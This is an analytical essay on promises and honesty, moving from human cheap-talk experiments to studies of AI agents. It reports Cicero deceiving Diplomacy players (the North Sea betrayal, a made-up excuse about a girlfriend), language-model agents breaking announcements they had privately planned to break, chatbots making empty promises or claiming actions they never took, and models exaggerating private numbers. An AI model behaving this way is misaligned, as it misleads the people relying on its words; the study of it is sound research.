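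Participants played 21 rounds and changed partners after each one. The computer randomly chose the sender in each pair. Participants were paired only with others in their own matching group of eight, so that each group's results were independent of the rest. Sim and Seq had four groups each, and the two message treatments had eight each. Senders facing the intermediate return changed their behaviour considerably over the first ten rounds, so the analysis covers rounds 11 to 21.

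### What the senders did

Senders almost never contributed when the return was low and almost always did when it was high, whatever kind of message they could send. The treatments differed only when the return was intermediate.

| What the receiver saw | Senders who contributed at the intermediate return | Receivers who contributed after an encouraging signal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Sim) | 13.2% | 39.2% (no signal) |
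| The sender's action (Seq) | 80.9% | 88.0% |
| A message about the return (Words(s)) | 14.0% | 60.8% |
| A message about the action (Words(x)) | 33.1% | 52.8% |

Senders who talked about their own action contributed more than twice as often as those who talked about the return (33.1% against 14.0%, p = 0.03). They were also truthful about twice as often (41.1% against 20.6%), though this difference is just short of significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.06).

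Both tests compare eight group averages with eight others. In the working paper's data, contribution rates ranged from 12% to 65% across the Words(x) groups and from 0% to 35% across the Words(s) groups.

The published percentages also imply that, at the intermediate return in Words(x), about 24% of senders truthfully said they would contribute and another 18% truthfully said they would not. About 49% said they would contribute but kept the money, and the remaining 10% or so said they wouldn't contribute but did.

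Even with the kind of message that produced more honesty, senders kept only about a third of their promises to contribute when the return was intermediate. More than two-fifths of the truthful messages came from people who said they would keep their money. Those people were honest about their intentions, but this isn't the kind of honesty people usually mean when they say that promises encourage cooperation.

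### Ten points or sixty

Lying about the return may have been more common because telling the truth about it reduced the sender's earnings more. A sender facing the intermediate return earns 100 points by misleading the receiver and keeping the money. In Words(x), the sender can avoid lying by saying "I contribute" and doing it, which earns 90 points, 10 less than misleading the receiver. In Words(s), the only way to avoid lying is to say that the return is intermediate. The receiver then keeps the money and the sender earns 40 points, 60 less than by misleading the receiver.

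Serra-Garcia and colleagues model a dislike of lying as a fixed number of points that the sender loses by telling a lie. If this loss is below 10 points, the sender lies in both treatments. If it is between 10 and 60, the sender keeps a promise to contribute but still lies about the return. If it is above 60, the sender is honest in both treatments. They had predicted that the loss would be below 10 points, so the kind of message would make no difference.

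If people would give up between 10 and 60 points to avoid either kind of lie, that would explain the difference without giving promises any special status. Honesty cost 7 cents in Words(x) and 42 cents in Words(s), so someone who would give up 20 cents to avoid either lie would keep a promise in the first treatment and lie in the second.

### A report in place of a promise

To separate these explanations, Serra-Garcia and colleagues added a treatment called Report(x). The sender first chose whether to contribute and then, on a separate screen, sent either "I have contributed" or "I have not contributed". A sender could still avoid lying by giving up 10 points and contributing. But the message was now about a choice the sender had already made, so it no longer resembled a promise.

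In Words(x), contributions fell to 17.6% at the intermediate return, close to the 14.0% among senders who talked about the return. They should have stayed at about the same level if the low cost of honesty explained the results. Senders claimed "I have contributed" in 88.2% of cases, so they lied about what they had just done in at least 70% of cases.

Serra-Garcia and colleagues conclude that people are especially reluctant to break promises. They suggest that speakers may feel less responsible for the accuracy of a statement when they can't change the fact it describes.

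The drop from 33.1% to 17.6% is weaker evidence for this explanation than it looks. The p-value is 0.06 on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test, like those used for the main results, would roughly double the p-value.

A referee also pointed out that senders in Words(s) had three messages to choose from, while those in Words(x) had two. Serra-Garcia and colleagues ran another treatment in which senders could say only that the return was high or that it wasn't. Contributions at the intermediate return were 23%, not significantly different from the original 14%. But 23% is about halfway between 14% and 33.1%, so the number of messages could account for part of the gap.

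### Later evidence on promises

Bhattacharya, Nielsen and Sengupta's *Timing of Communication* (2019) found the opposite pattern in an experiment on the timing of messages. A worker had four minutes to divide between a joint project and a personal one. Work on the joint project made a manager's investment more likely to succeed, while the personal project paid the worker directly. The worker also received a fixed payment if the manager invested, and so had a reason to exaggerate. Some workers told the manager beforehand how much they would do for the joint project, and others reported afterwards how much they had done.

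Workers who sent their message before doing the work overstated it by 81%, compared with 41% for those who sent it afterwards. The first group both claimed more and did less. Bhattacharya and colleagues found largely the same pattern in a simpler game where players only chose between two actions, which suggests that the larger exaggeration was not just due to the difficulty of predicting one's own output.

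They also point out that senders in Words(x) chose their message and their action on the same screen. "I contribute" was therefore more a description of a choice they were making than a promise about the future. A promise may be easier to break when time passes between making it and having to keep it.

A longer gap doesn't always weaken promises, though. In *Trust and Promises over Time*, Ederer and Schneider found that communication, mostly promises, raised cooperation and trustworthiness by about 50%, even when three weeks passed between the message and the choice. They compared people who could communicate with people who couldn't, so the increase includes any effects of communication besides those of promises.

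Promises might also go along with cooperation without causing it. In a trust game, Ismayilov and Potters (2015), in *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?*, found that people who made promises behaved more cooperatively, even when the other player never received the message. But when the experimenters ruled out promises, average cooperation didn't fall. Ismayilov and Potters conclude that cooperative people are simply more likely to make promises. (Potters was also one of the authors of the study comparing the two kinds of lie.)

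This explanation doesn't account for the difference between Words(s) and Words(x), because the experimenters decided which kind of message each group could send, so cooperative people couldn't choose to be in the group that made promises. The explanation matters for studies that compare people who chose to make promises with people who chose not to.

Whether people volunteer their promises may also matter. In a later experiment, Ismayilov and Potters (2017) found that promises that a third party requested did less to increase cooperation than promises people offered on their own. Senders in Words(x) had to send one of two messages, which may be one reason so many broke their word.

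### What receivers learned from "I contribute"

An announcement about the sender's action also gave receivers some information about the return. The table shows how likely each return was after an encouraging signal, given how senders actually behaved.

| Signal | Low return | Intermediate return | High return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receiver saw the sender contribute | 2% | 50% | 48% |
| "The return is high" | 6% | 45% | 49% |
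| "I contribute" | 7% | 46% | 47% |

After the message "I contribute", a receiver could be fairly sure that the return wasn't low, but had almost no idea whether it was intermediate or high. A receiver who saw the sender contribute was left with nearly the same uncertainty. Receivers could learn about the project from the announcement because senders rarely made it when the return was low. Senders had nothing to gain by making it then, since at the low return a sender who keeps the money earns 40 whatever the receiver does.

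The discouraging messages were less alike in how reliably they indicated a low return. The chance that the return was low was 93% after "the return is low" but only 66% after "I do not contribute", because some senders also sent the second message at the other two returns.

If the three returns are equally likely, these message frequencies imply that messages about the return carried about 0.55 bits of information about the return, and messages about the action carried about 0.33 bits. Messages about the return were more informative overall, even though senders lied more often in them when the return was intermediate. The share of true messages is a poor guide to how much a receiver can learn, as in the example of the scout that always reports the opposite of the bridge's condition.

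Receivers responded much more strongly to actions than to words. They contributed 88.0% of the time after seeing the sender contribute, but only 52.8% of the time after reading "I contribute". Their caution was reasonable, because a sender who sent this message at the intermediate return usually kept the money. Contributing after reading it earned a receiver only about 2 points more on average than keeping the money.

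### When full disclosure leaves both players worse off

In this game, a sender who always keeps its word can help the receiver more than one who always tells the truth about the return. The table compares average earnings across the three returns when the receiver makes the best response to each kind of sender.

| How the sender behaves | Sender's average | Receiver's average |
|---|---|---|
| Sends no message | 46.7 | 80.0 |
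| Claims the return is high when it is intermediate, and keeps the money | 106.7 | 83.3 |
| Always reports the return truthfully | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Announces its action truthfully, and contributes unless the return is low | 103.3 | 103.3 |

The difference between the last two rows comes entirely from the intermediate return. If the sender reveals it, each player can see that keeping the money pays more, so both keep it and earn 40. If the sender says only "I contribute" and means it, the receiver knows that the return is either intermediate or high. Contributing then has the higher expected payoff, and both players earn 90 when the return turns out to be intermediate.

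Also telling the receiver the true return would undo this. A receiver who knew that the return was intermediate and that the sender would contribute could earn 100 by keeping the money, instead of 90 by contributing. The sender would expect this and wouldn't contribute either. Pooling the intermediate and high returns therefore benefits both the receiver and the sender, provided the sender keeps its word.

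At the intermediate return, a sender who promises to contribute but keeps the money earns 100 points, while one who contributes as promised earns 90 plus the matching reward. A matching reward of more than 10 points would therefore be enough to make the sender keep the promise. Rewarding accurate reports about the return instead, with a bonus large enough to prevent lies, would leave each player with 40 points from the game whenever the return was intermediate.

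This works because the sender's decision to contribute depends on the return, and because the receiver doesn't need to distinguish the intermediate return from the high one, but neither is true at the bridge.

In the experiment, the extra honesty in Words(x) didn't make the players better off overall. Together, they earned 74.7% of the maximum possible, compared with 75.8% when senders talked about the return and 72.8% when senders couldn't send messages. None of these differences was statistically significant. When receivers could see what the sender had done, the players earned 89.1% of the maximum.

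## Agents that announce their moves in Diplomacy and in promise games

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command European powers on the eve of the First World War and compete for territories called supply centres. Before each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, and then all give their orders simultaneously. A player can order a unit to support another player's attack, and much of the negotiation is about such support, but players don't have to do what they say they will.

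In Diplomacy, every player can see the whole board, so lying about where an army stands gains nothing. Players can hide only their plans and their private conversations. "I will support you into Sweden" announces an action, and the listener learns whether it was honest when the orders are revealed. "Turkey asked me to attack you" is a claim about the world, which a listener who wasn't in that conversation can't check. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) lists news about third parties among the main kinds of message in the game, along with talk about moves and alliances.

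### How Cicero chose its words

In 2022, Meta anonymously entered an AI system called Cicero in an online Diplomacy league. Over 40 games it scored more than twice the average of the human players and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe its two main parts in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. A planning program predicts what the other players will do and picks Cicero's moves. A language model then writes the messages, with the planned moves as part of its input.

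Bakhtin and colleagues needed to label human messages with the moves they were about, so that the language model could learn how messages relate to moves. The sender's final orders were a poor label, because the sender might have been lying or might have changed plans later. They therefore trained their labelling model only on cases where a lie detector classified the player as not lying about orders. They call these cases "truthful", but they selected for honesty about intentions, so a player who kept every promise but made up conversations with Turkey could have passed.

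During play, the language model receives the move that Cicero intends to make that turn. Cicero's makers write that this choice "maximizes Cicero's honesty" and its ability to coordinate. But a message based on a planned attack may warn the victim. Filters discard messages that make no sense, don't fit the plan or are strategically poor. When experts rated unfiltered messages from 126 situations, they found 93% consistent with the plan, compared with 83% when the language model was given the board but not the plan.

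This design ties Cicero's announcements more closely to its plans than to its actions. Cicero recomputes its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and it plays the latest version, so it can tell England one thing in good faith and then change course after hearing from Germany. The tie is weaker still for later turns, because the planning program supplies only the current move. The "planned" moves for later turns come from a model that imitates human players. A promise about next year therefore reflects what a person in Cicero's place would probably do, and Cicero may not have decided anything about that year.

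### The case against Cicero

Cicero's makers said they trained it to be "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined records of its games and argued that it did not behave that way.

In one game Cicero played France and agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. It had also agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, but soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, as Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement and explained that it had expected Russia to strike first. Another time, Cicero went offline for ten minutes because of a technical failure. When a player asked where it had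 been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

The demilitarised zone and the attack on Russia could be changes of plan, which Cicero's design allows. Park and colleagues point out that a change of plan can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had agreed the betrayal with Germany before it made the promise to England. But the promise was conditional and may have been about a later turn, and the message only had to match Cicero's move for the current turn. That would explain how a system built to state its plans could make such a promise, but it still misled England.

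These examples show that Cicero deceived people, but not how often, because Park and colleagues chose them as illustrations. We therefore can't judge from them whether Cicero was "largely honest", which is a claim about frequency.

Cicero's statement that it was on the phone with its girlfriend is a different kind of falsehood, a claim about the world that mentions no move. Tying Cicero's messages to its planned moves, however closely, would not prevent such a claim, since the plan for the next turn is the same whether Cicero says it was offline or on the phone.

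### Broken commitments and lies, counted separately

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 Diplomacy games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero and knew that at least one opponent was a machine. Cicero won 20 of them.

By their definition, a player breaks a commitment when it commits to a move in a message but leaves that move out of its final orders. Accepting another player's proposal counts as committing. The reason for the change doesn't matter, so if Germany agrees to move to Sweden but goes to Denmark to hold off France, without telling England, it has broken its commitment even if it never meant to deceive.

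Wongkamjan and colleagues count lies separately from broken commitments because each can happen without the other. A player who makes an honest mistake with an order breaks a commitment without lying, and a player who lies about what Turkey said breaks no commitment. The researchers used a program to search for broken commitments by comparing messages with orders. To identify lies, they asked the human players to label every message they sent as a truth, a lie or neutral.

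| Sender and receiver | Messages | Broken commitments found |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) |
| A person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) |
| A person to a person | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) |

People broke commitments with each other about twice as often as Cicero broke them with people. All the percentages are shares of messages, including greetings and questions, so the share of promises that players broke must be higher. About half of the messages the detector flags are not broken commitments, and it misses nearly three in ten of those that are. The comparison holds if the detector makes these errors equally often with people and with Cicero, but it may not, because the two wrote differently enough for players to get quite good at telling them apart.

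Human players labelled 318 of their own messages as lies. They lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of their messages to each other. The detector found only 98 broken commitments by human players, so it missed at least 220 of the lies, or more than two-thirds, even if all 98 were lies. Some of the missed lies may be promises it should have caught. It can't catch lies that don't state a specific move, such as a false agreement to form an alliance, and lies about other players are outside its scope.

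Cicero couldn't label its own messages, so there is no such count for it. The human players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as suspect, against 7.1% of those from other people. But they caught only five of the 45 lies they told each other, so their suspicions are weak evidence. Cicero's better record therefore covers only promises about moves.

### When the other players punish

The idea of a broken commitment in Diplomacy comes from *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár et al., 2022). Its agents agree on contracts about the moves each will make, without using natural language. Agents that can make contracts outperform those that can't. But a group of agents that keep their contracts is vulnerable to one that signs a contract and then plays whatever move is best for itself, assuming its partner will comply.

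Punishment was the most effective defence. Some agents responded to a broken contract by trying to hurt the offender for the rest of the game, which greatly reduced the advantage of breaking contracts. Kramár and colleagues also trained an agent to work out when breaking a contract would still benefit it. This agent honoured more than 99.7% of its contracts and broke the others mostly late in the game, when the victim had less chance to retaliate.

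Punishment has much the same effect here as a matching reward, except that the other players administer it. It works because all orders become public, so the victim always learns that its partner has broken the contract and when. A lie about a private conversation would leave no such record on the board. Kramár and colleagues describe the effect of sanctions as mostly truthful communication, but every contract is about moves, so the sanctions specifically secured honesty about intentions.

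### Announcements that the experimenters wrote

A game of Diplomacy takes hours, and players' promises are often vague. Two studies from 2026 by overlapping teams tested language models in six much simpler games, where a program can check exactly whether each action matches the announcement.

| Game | Each player chooses | Each player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | A cheap or an expensive meal | The value of the meal (5 or 10), minus an equal share of the bill (the meals cost 2 and 8) |
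| El Farol Bar | To go to the bar or stay at home | 10 for going if fewer than half go, −5 for going otherwise, 0 for staying |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | To volunteer or not | 0 for volunteering; otherwise 1 if somebody else volunteers and −5 if nobody does |
| Tragedy of the Commons | To catch 0 to 5 fish | The catch, or nothing if the group catches more than 3 fish per player |
| Public Goods | To contribute 0 to 5 tokens | The tokens kept, plus an equal share of 1.5 times all contributions |
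| Weakest Link | An effort of 0 to 5 | 3 times the lowest effort in the group, minus 2 times the player's own effort |

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, from April, tested nine models on every distinct combination of announcements in groups of three, four and five. The experimenters wrote the announcements, told the model in a prompt what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, and asked what it would actually do. The other players existed only as announcements. On average, the models departed from their own announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

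The paper calls every departure a lie, which is hard to accept. The model supplied only the action, not the plan or the announcement. It had no plan when the announcement was supposedly made, so it can't have been insincere, and it had nobody to mislead. At most, it broke a commitment that somebody else had made in its name.

The rate of 56.6% should also be compared with a baseline, such as the rate for a player that ignores its own announcement and responds only to the others'. For any given set of announcements by the others, this player makes the same choice whatever it has announced. In a game with two options, its choice matches one of its two possible announcements and departs from the other, so it "lies" 50% of the time. With six options, it departs from five of the six possible announcements, or 83%. Three of the games have two options and three have six, so the baseline averages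 66.7%.

GPT-5-mini's average is 66.7%. Its rate is 50% in every two-option game and 83% in every six-option game, at all three group sizes, which is what we would expect from a player that ignored its announcement. Most of the other models scored below this baseline, so the sentence about what they had announced seems to have made them slightly less likely to choose a different move.

Some broken promises also helped everyone. In one scenario with three players, the model announces a catch of 2 fish and the others announce 4 each. If all three keep their word, they catch 10 fish, one more than the lake can sustain, and nobody gets anything. If the model catches only 1 fish, it saves the lake, and the paper classifies this as a "win-win" lie. Models took a win-win option 72.9% of the time when one was available. When they could gain only by making the group worse off, they did so 38.4% of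 the time.

The study also examined whether the models showed any awareness of going back on their word. Another model, GPT-5.1, classified their explanations for 20,428 departures. About half didn't mention the announcement, and another 4% mentioned it but not the departure from it. In 30%, the explanation acknowledged the change in neutral terms, such as reconsidering. Only the remaining 16% openly described breaking a promise or reasoned about the announcement as a strategic move. The paper concludes that most models break promises without stated awareness. Explanations with no acknowledgement make up a small majority of the pooled departures, but a majority for only four of the nine models individually, unless neutral acknowledgements also count as unawareness. The share with no acknowledgement ranges from 21% for Qwen3-235B to 89% for GPT-5-nano. The prompt also asked only for brief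 reasoning, so a model that never made the announcement had little reason to mention it.

The paper assigns the announcements so that every model faces the same choices, which is a good reason. It adds that models that depart from assigned commitments would probably depart from their own as well. But an agent that writes its own announcement can announce what it is going to do, and the July study gives some reason to doubt the paper's claim. In the Weakest Link game, GPT-5 departed from assigned announcements 83% of the time, while its successor GPT-5.2 departed from its own only 15% of the time. The July games also lasted ten rounds, so the assignment isn't the only difference.

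### Agents that plan, announce and act

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent privately wrote down what it planned to do and what it would say. The agents then made their announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, and chose their actions in private. After each round, they saw everything that had happened and rated their trust in each other from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of announcements that agents broke when all five ran on the same model.

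| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7 | 26.7 | 98.4 |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3 | 36.6 | 98.6 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2 | 61.9 | 65.7 |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2 | 53.8 | 10.1 |
| Public Goods | 25.5 | 19.8 | 87.6 |
| Weakest Link | 15.3 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

The rates run from 0% to 98.6%, depending on the game and the model. Shi and colleagues attribute this range to a single model, but in their figures the two extremes come from different models, Claude in the Weakest Link game and Llama in the bar game. Each model's rate still varies greatly between games. Llama almost always broke its announcements about meals but seldom broke those about fish, so a model's score in one game doesn't reliably predict its score in another.

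The agents wrote down their private plans, so Shi and colleagues could tell whether a broken announcement was false from the start or the agent abandoned it later. They call it premeditated if it already differed from the private plan. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of them were premeditated. For GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, the share was only 4.5%. There the agents mostly announced what they planned and changed course after hearing the others. This makes sense in a game where a player wants somebody to volunteer but would prefer that someone else do it.

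A written plan is still only text the model produced, and as Shi and colleagues say, it may not reflect the computation behind the action. The prompt also had separate questions for the planned action and the planned announcement, which suggests to the model that the two might differ.

When honesty improved over the ten rounds, cooperation didn't always follow. Five Claude agents in the Diner's Dilemma all broke their announcements in the first round. In the second round only 6% did, and the rate stayed below 30% from then on. But they earned almost exactly 2 in every round, which is what everyone gets when everyone orders the expensive meal. They had kept ordering the expensive meal and mostly stopped announcing "cheap". Their trust in each other still rose from 1 to nearly 3.

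The Public Goods game separates the two even more clearly. GPT and Claude agents both broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and fewer than one in ten in the last. By then the Claude agents were contributing about 2 tokens each, judging from their payoffs, and the GPT agents almost nothing. A reward for matching actions to announcements would have given both groups nearly full marks in that last round.

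### The diners who said "expensive"

Llama's agents did the reverse in the Diner's Dilemma. They announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They broke 98.4% of their announcements and earned an average of 2.99 each, just under the maximum of 3 that all five diners can earn at once. GPT's agents broke nearly as many announcements, but they ordered the expensive meal and earned 2.

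The Llama agents announced false orders, but they behaved so regularly that they had no reason to find each other's orders hard to predict. Even so, they gave each other an average trust score of 1.07, close to the lowest possible. The scale describes a 1 as a player who will definitely "defect/lie", which combines defecting and lying, although these agents misstated their orders and cooperated almost without exception.

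The case also shows the difference between literal matching, speaker consistency and predictability. These agents would earn almost no reward for literal matches between their words and their orders. Their speaker consistency would also be close to zero, but only because they hardly ever vary their words or their orders. A partner who has seen a few rounds can still predict their orders almost perfectly from the record alone. If a matching reward led the agents to change their orders instead of their words, everyone's payoff would fall from 3 to 2.

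A single Llama agent earned less than the others at a table with four agents from another company. When it announced first, it earned 0.82 per round with GPT agents, who earned 2.37, and 0.02 with Claude agents, who earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats other agents' announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. If the other four always ordered the expensive meal, these payoffs imply that the Llama agent ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT agents and 52% with Claude agents.

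That explanation doesn't fit the all-Llama tables very well, where agents heard "expensive" from everyone and ordered cheap anyway. Llama also didn't always lose. When two Llama agents sat with three GPT agents, they earned 4.38 each, nearly 3 more than the GPT agents did. A developer probably can't assume that agents built on different models will take an announcement the same way.

Newer models show similar gaps between conciliatory words and later moves. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, told pairs of agents how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had gone, let them apologise and then had them play again. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its opponent had exploited it, and then refused to cooperate even when the opponent did. In a version where agents could pay compensation, paid apologies from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro after a one-sided defection led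 to mutual cooperation, while those from Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral did not. An apology names no future action, so a program that compares announcements with actions has nothing to score, though the recipient may well hear a promise to do better. (The agents were also apologising for a round that the experimenters had made up, much as the models in April answered for announcements they never made.)

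### Promises the agent has no means to keep

The agents in these games could always have done what they announced. But a chatbot may promise a reminder tomorrow when it has no way to send one. Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment. In October 2026 they gave models 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder to pay the rent, and varied which tools the models had.

With no tools and no information about their own setup, four small open models failed in 45.9% of responses. In 37.2% they made a promise they couldn't keep, and in 8.7% they claimed to have done something they hadn't. A program did the scoring and sometimes raised false alarms, but even on the least favourable reading of a check against human labels, the failure rate was at least 31.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of responses, because it usually declined the request or explained how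 the user could get the reminder some other way, and neither counts as a failure. (It was also the judge, so it was marking its own work.)

The models fail partly because they lack information about their situation. When Tang and colleagues added a few sentences to the prompt saying that the model runs only when the user writes and can't contact anyone, the small models' failure rate fell from 45.9% to 25.0%. Many of the empty promises therefore look like honest mistakes. The remaining failures are harder to excuse, because the prompt stated that the model couldn't do what it was promising.

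When the model did have a scheduling tool, its failure rate was about 15% with or without the same sentences. In 7.6% of the cases where the promise needed a tool call, some models said "I'll remind you at 9 am" but never called the tool.

A scorer that compares a message with the sender's next action can't score a promise that falls due tomorrow. Tang and colleagues instead check the promise against the agent's tools and setup, which they can do as soon as the agent makes it. For this purpose, the setup is a fact about the state, and a reward for matching messages to actions doesn't use it.

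### Decisions that follow the words and not the reasons

Agents sometimes do what they say they will. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), language models playing poker stated a decision before acting on it. When they put the decision on a labelled line, the action contradicted it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When a program instead guessed the decision from the free text of the reasoning, the apparent contradiction rate was 26% for Claude and 22% for Gemini, but most of those contradictions were the program's mistakes. For example, a player who writes "I could call here, but raising is stronger" mentions two actions, and the program often picked the wrong one. Studies that extract promises from ordinary conversation, as the Diplomacy detector does, risk making the same mistake.

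These low rates aren't directly comparable with the 98.6% at the bar. The stated decision was part of the agent's own answer, and no opponent saw it, so the agent had nothing to gain by stating one action and taking another.

The steps before the decision were much less reliable. In a separate test, Wang had Claude write out its estimated chance of winning, the chance it would need for a call to break even, the rule for choosing and then its decision. In one hand, Claude put its chance of winning at 42% and the break-even chance at 16.7%. It restated the rule, which was to raise if its chance of winning was more than 5 points above the break-even chance, and then called, citing the "marginal strength" of its hand. Claude misapplied its own rule 218 times, and in 217 of those it acted more cautiously than the rule required.

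The agent's estimates were also often wrong. In 31% of the decisions for which it gave a chance of winning, its figure was more than 15 points away from the one Wang computed by simulation. These were errors and not lies, but a partner who trusted the estimates because the agent almost always did what it said it would do would have been making a mistake.

### When everyone already knows the rules

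In both studies of the six games, the prompt gives each agent the complete rules and payoffs, and there is no hidden state. The uncertainty about the state, $H(S)$, is therefore zero. A message can't remove more uncertainty than there is, so

$$I(M;S)\le H(S)=0$$

The agents in these games all knew the same facts about the game, so none could inform or deceive another about them. Claude's agents kept their word in all 1,000 of their choices in the Weakest Link game and earned the maximum every time. That is a perfect score for honesty about intentions, but it doesn't show whether the model would lie about private facts when it would benefit.

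Diplomacy has private facts, since nobody else hears what Turkey said to Austria. But the methods researchers have used there all deal with moves. Cicero's messages depend on its planned moves, the detector compares messages with orders, and the contracts specify which moves each side will make.

A small change to the fishing game would let an agent lie about a fact, as tests with private facts do. Suppose five fishermen share a lake that can sustain a catch of 15, and only one of them knows the limit. An equal share would be 3 each. The one who knows says, "The limit is 13, and I am going to catch 5." The other four believe him and stop at 2 each. He catches 5, as announced, and the lake survives. By the measures in both studies, this would count as a kept promise, even though he lied about the limit.

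## Language models reporting facts only they can see

The fisherman who gave the lake's limit as 13 instead of 15 had a reason to understate it slightly, but he had nothing to gain from going lower, since he could catch at most 5 fish himself.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled this kind of partial conflict in 1982. In a simple version of their model, the sender sees a number ω, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It sends a cheap-talk message, and the receiver chooses an action $a$, also between 0 and 1. The receiver wants $a$ to equal the number. The sender wants it to be higher by a fixed amount $b$, called the bias. Each player's payoff falls with the square of the distance between the action and its own ideal:

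$$U_R=-(a-\omega)^2\qquad U_S=-(a-\omega-b)^2$$

As in Eccles and colleagues' digit game, the sender takes no action that a matching reward could score.

### Why exact reports break down

Suppose the bias is 0.12 and the receiver believes every report. A sender that sees 0.30 wants the receiver to choose 0.42, so it says "0.42". If the receiver learns to subtract 0.12, the sender can say "0.54" instead. The same problem arises with any code in which each message reveals the number exactly, because a sender that sees 0.30 can send the message it would have sent at 0.42. Exact reports therefore can't be an equilibrium when there is any bias.

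Rougher reports can be. Suppose the sender says only which of several intervals contains the number. The receiver does best to choose the midpoint of that interval. Take a number $t$ on the boundary between two intervals, with length $L$ below it and $L'$ above it. The two messages lead to the actions $t-L/2$ and $t+L'/2$. At the boundary the sender has to be indifferent between them, so its ideal action must lie halfway:

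$$t+b=\frac{(t-L/2)+(t+L'/2)}{2}=t+\frac{L'-L}{4}$$

This gives $L'=L+4b$, so each interval is $4b$ longer than the one below it. Senders want to overstate, so a high claim has to cover a wider range to be believable.

With a bias of 0.12, two intervals have lengths $L$ and $L+0.48$. These add up to 1, so they are 0.26 and 0.74, and the receiver chooses 0.13 after "low" and 0.63 after "high". A sender that sees 0.20 wants the receiver to choose 0.32, which is closer to 0.13, so it truthfully says "low". One that sees 0.30 wants 0.42, which is closer to 0.63, so it truthfully says "high". Three intervals don't fit, because even if the first had no length, the other two would have lengths 0.48 and 0.96, which add up to more than 1. Once the bias reaches 0.25, two don't fit either, and the sender can't credibly say anything.

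### Eight models in the sender's place

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language models the sender's role. Each call showed a model the number to six decimal places, the bias and the payoff rule, and asked for one short message. The main design combined five biases, 200 numbers and three prompts: a neutral one, one instructing the model to maximise its own payoff, and one stating that accurate and honest communication was important.

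The original plan covered GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers later added four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) and some further tests, for a total of 39,569 calls. They left Llama out of the pooled results because 16.4% of its messages broke the required format, exceeding the 10% limit they had set in advance.

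The researchers fitted a statistical decoder in place of a receiving agent. The decoder learns from some of the messages how they relate to the true numbers, then estimates the numbers behind the rest. The researchers divided the range into 20 equal bins. Identifying the right bin takes $\log_2 20$, or about 4.32, bits, and normalised mutual information is the share of those bits that the messages supply.

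| Bias | Most intervals possible | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.815 |

At a bias of 0.12, the models' messages carried about 3.5 bits, compared with 0.8 bits in the most informative equilibrium. Hasani Balyani and colleagues review laboratory experiments in which people playing this game also tend to reveal more than the equilibrium predicts.

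### The true number plus the bias

The models revealed so much because they typically reported the true number plus their bias. With no bias, every model reported the number exactly. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of the true number plus 0.01. That figure covers all three prompts, so the models exaggerated even when prompted to be honest.

The models can't have followed the rule perfectly at larger biases, or the information score would have stayed near 1. One possible reason is that the true number plus the bias sometimes exceeds 1. A model that reports 1 in those cases would hide the differences between them, but at a bias of 0.12 this would lower the score by only about 0.04.

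It isn't completely clear that these reports were lies. Most messages were bare numbers, and the prompts didn't say what a number should stand for. A model that is given 0.30 and sends "0.42" may be misreporting the number, or it may be recommending 0.42 as the receiver's action, which would be advice, like telling the scout's partner to cross. But a receiver who needs to know the number will probably treat the message as evidence about it either way, and "0.42" is false as a report of the number.

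The harm depends on what the receiver knows about the sender. A receiver who knows the habit can subtract the bias and recover the number, much as a partner can reverse the reports of a scout that always says the opposite. One who takes the report at face value chooses an action that is too high. The table compares average losses at a bias of 0.12, for a sender that always adds exactly its bias. (In the first row, the receiver chooses 1 when the report is above 1.)

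| What happens | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver takes the exaggerated report at face value | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| The receiver subtracts the bias | 0 | 0.014 |
| Both play the two-interval equilibrium | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| The receiver ignores all messages | 0.083 | 0.098 |

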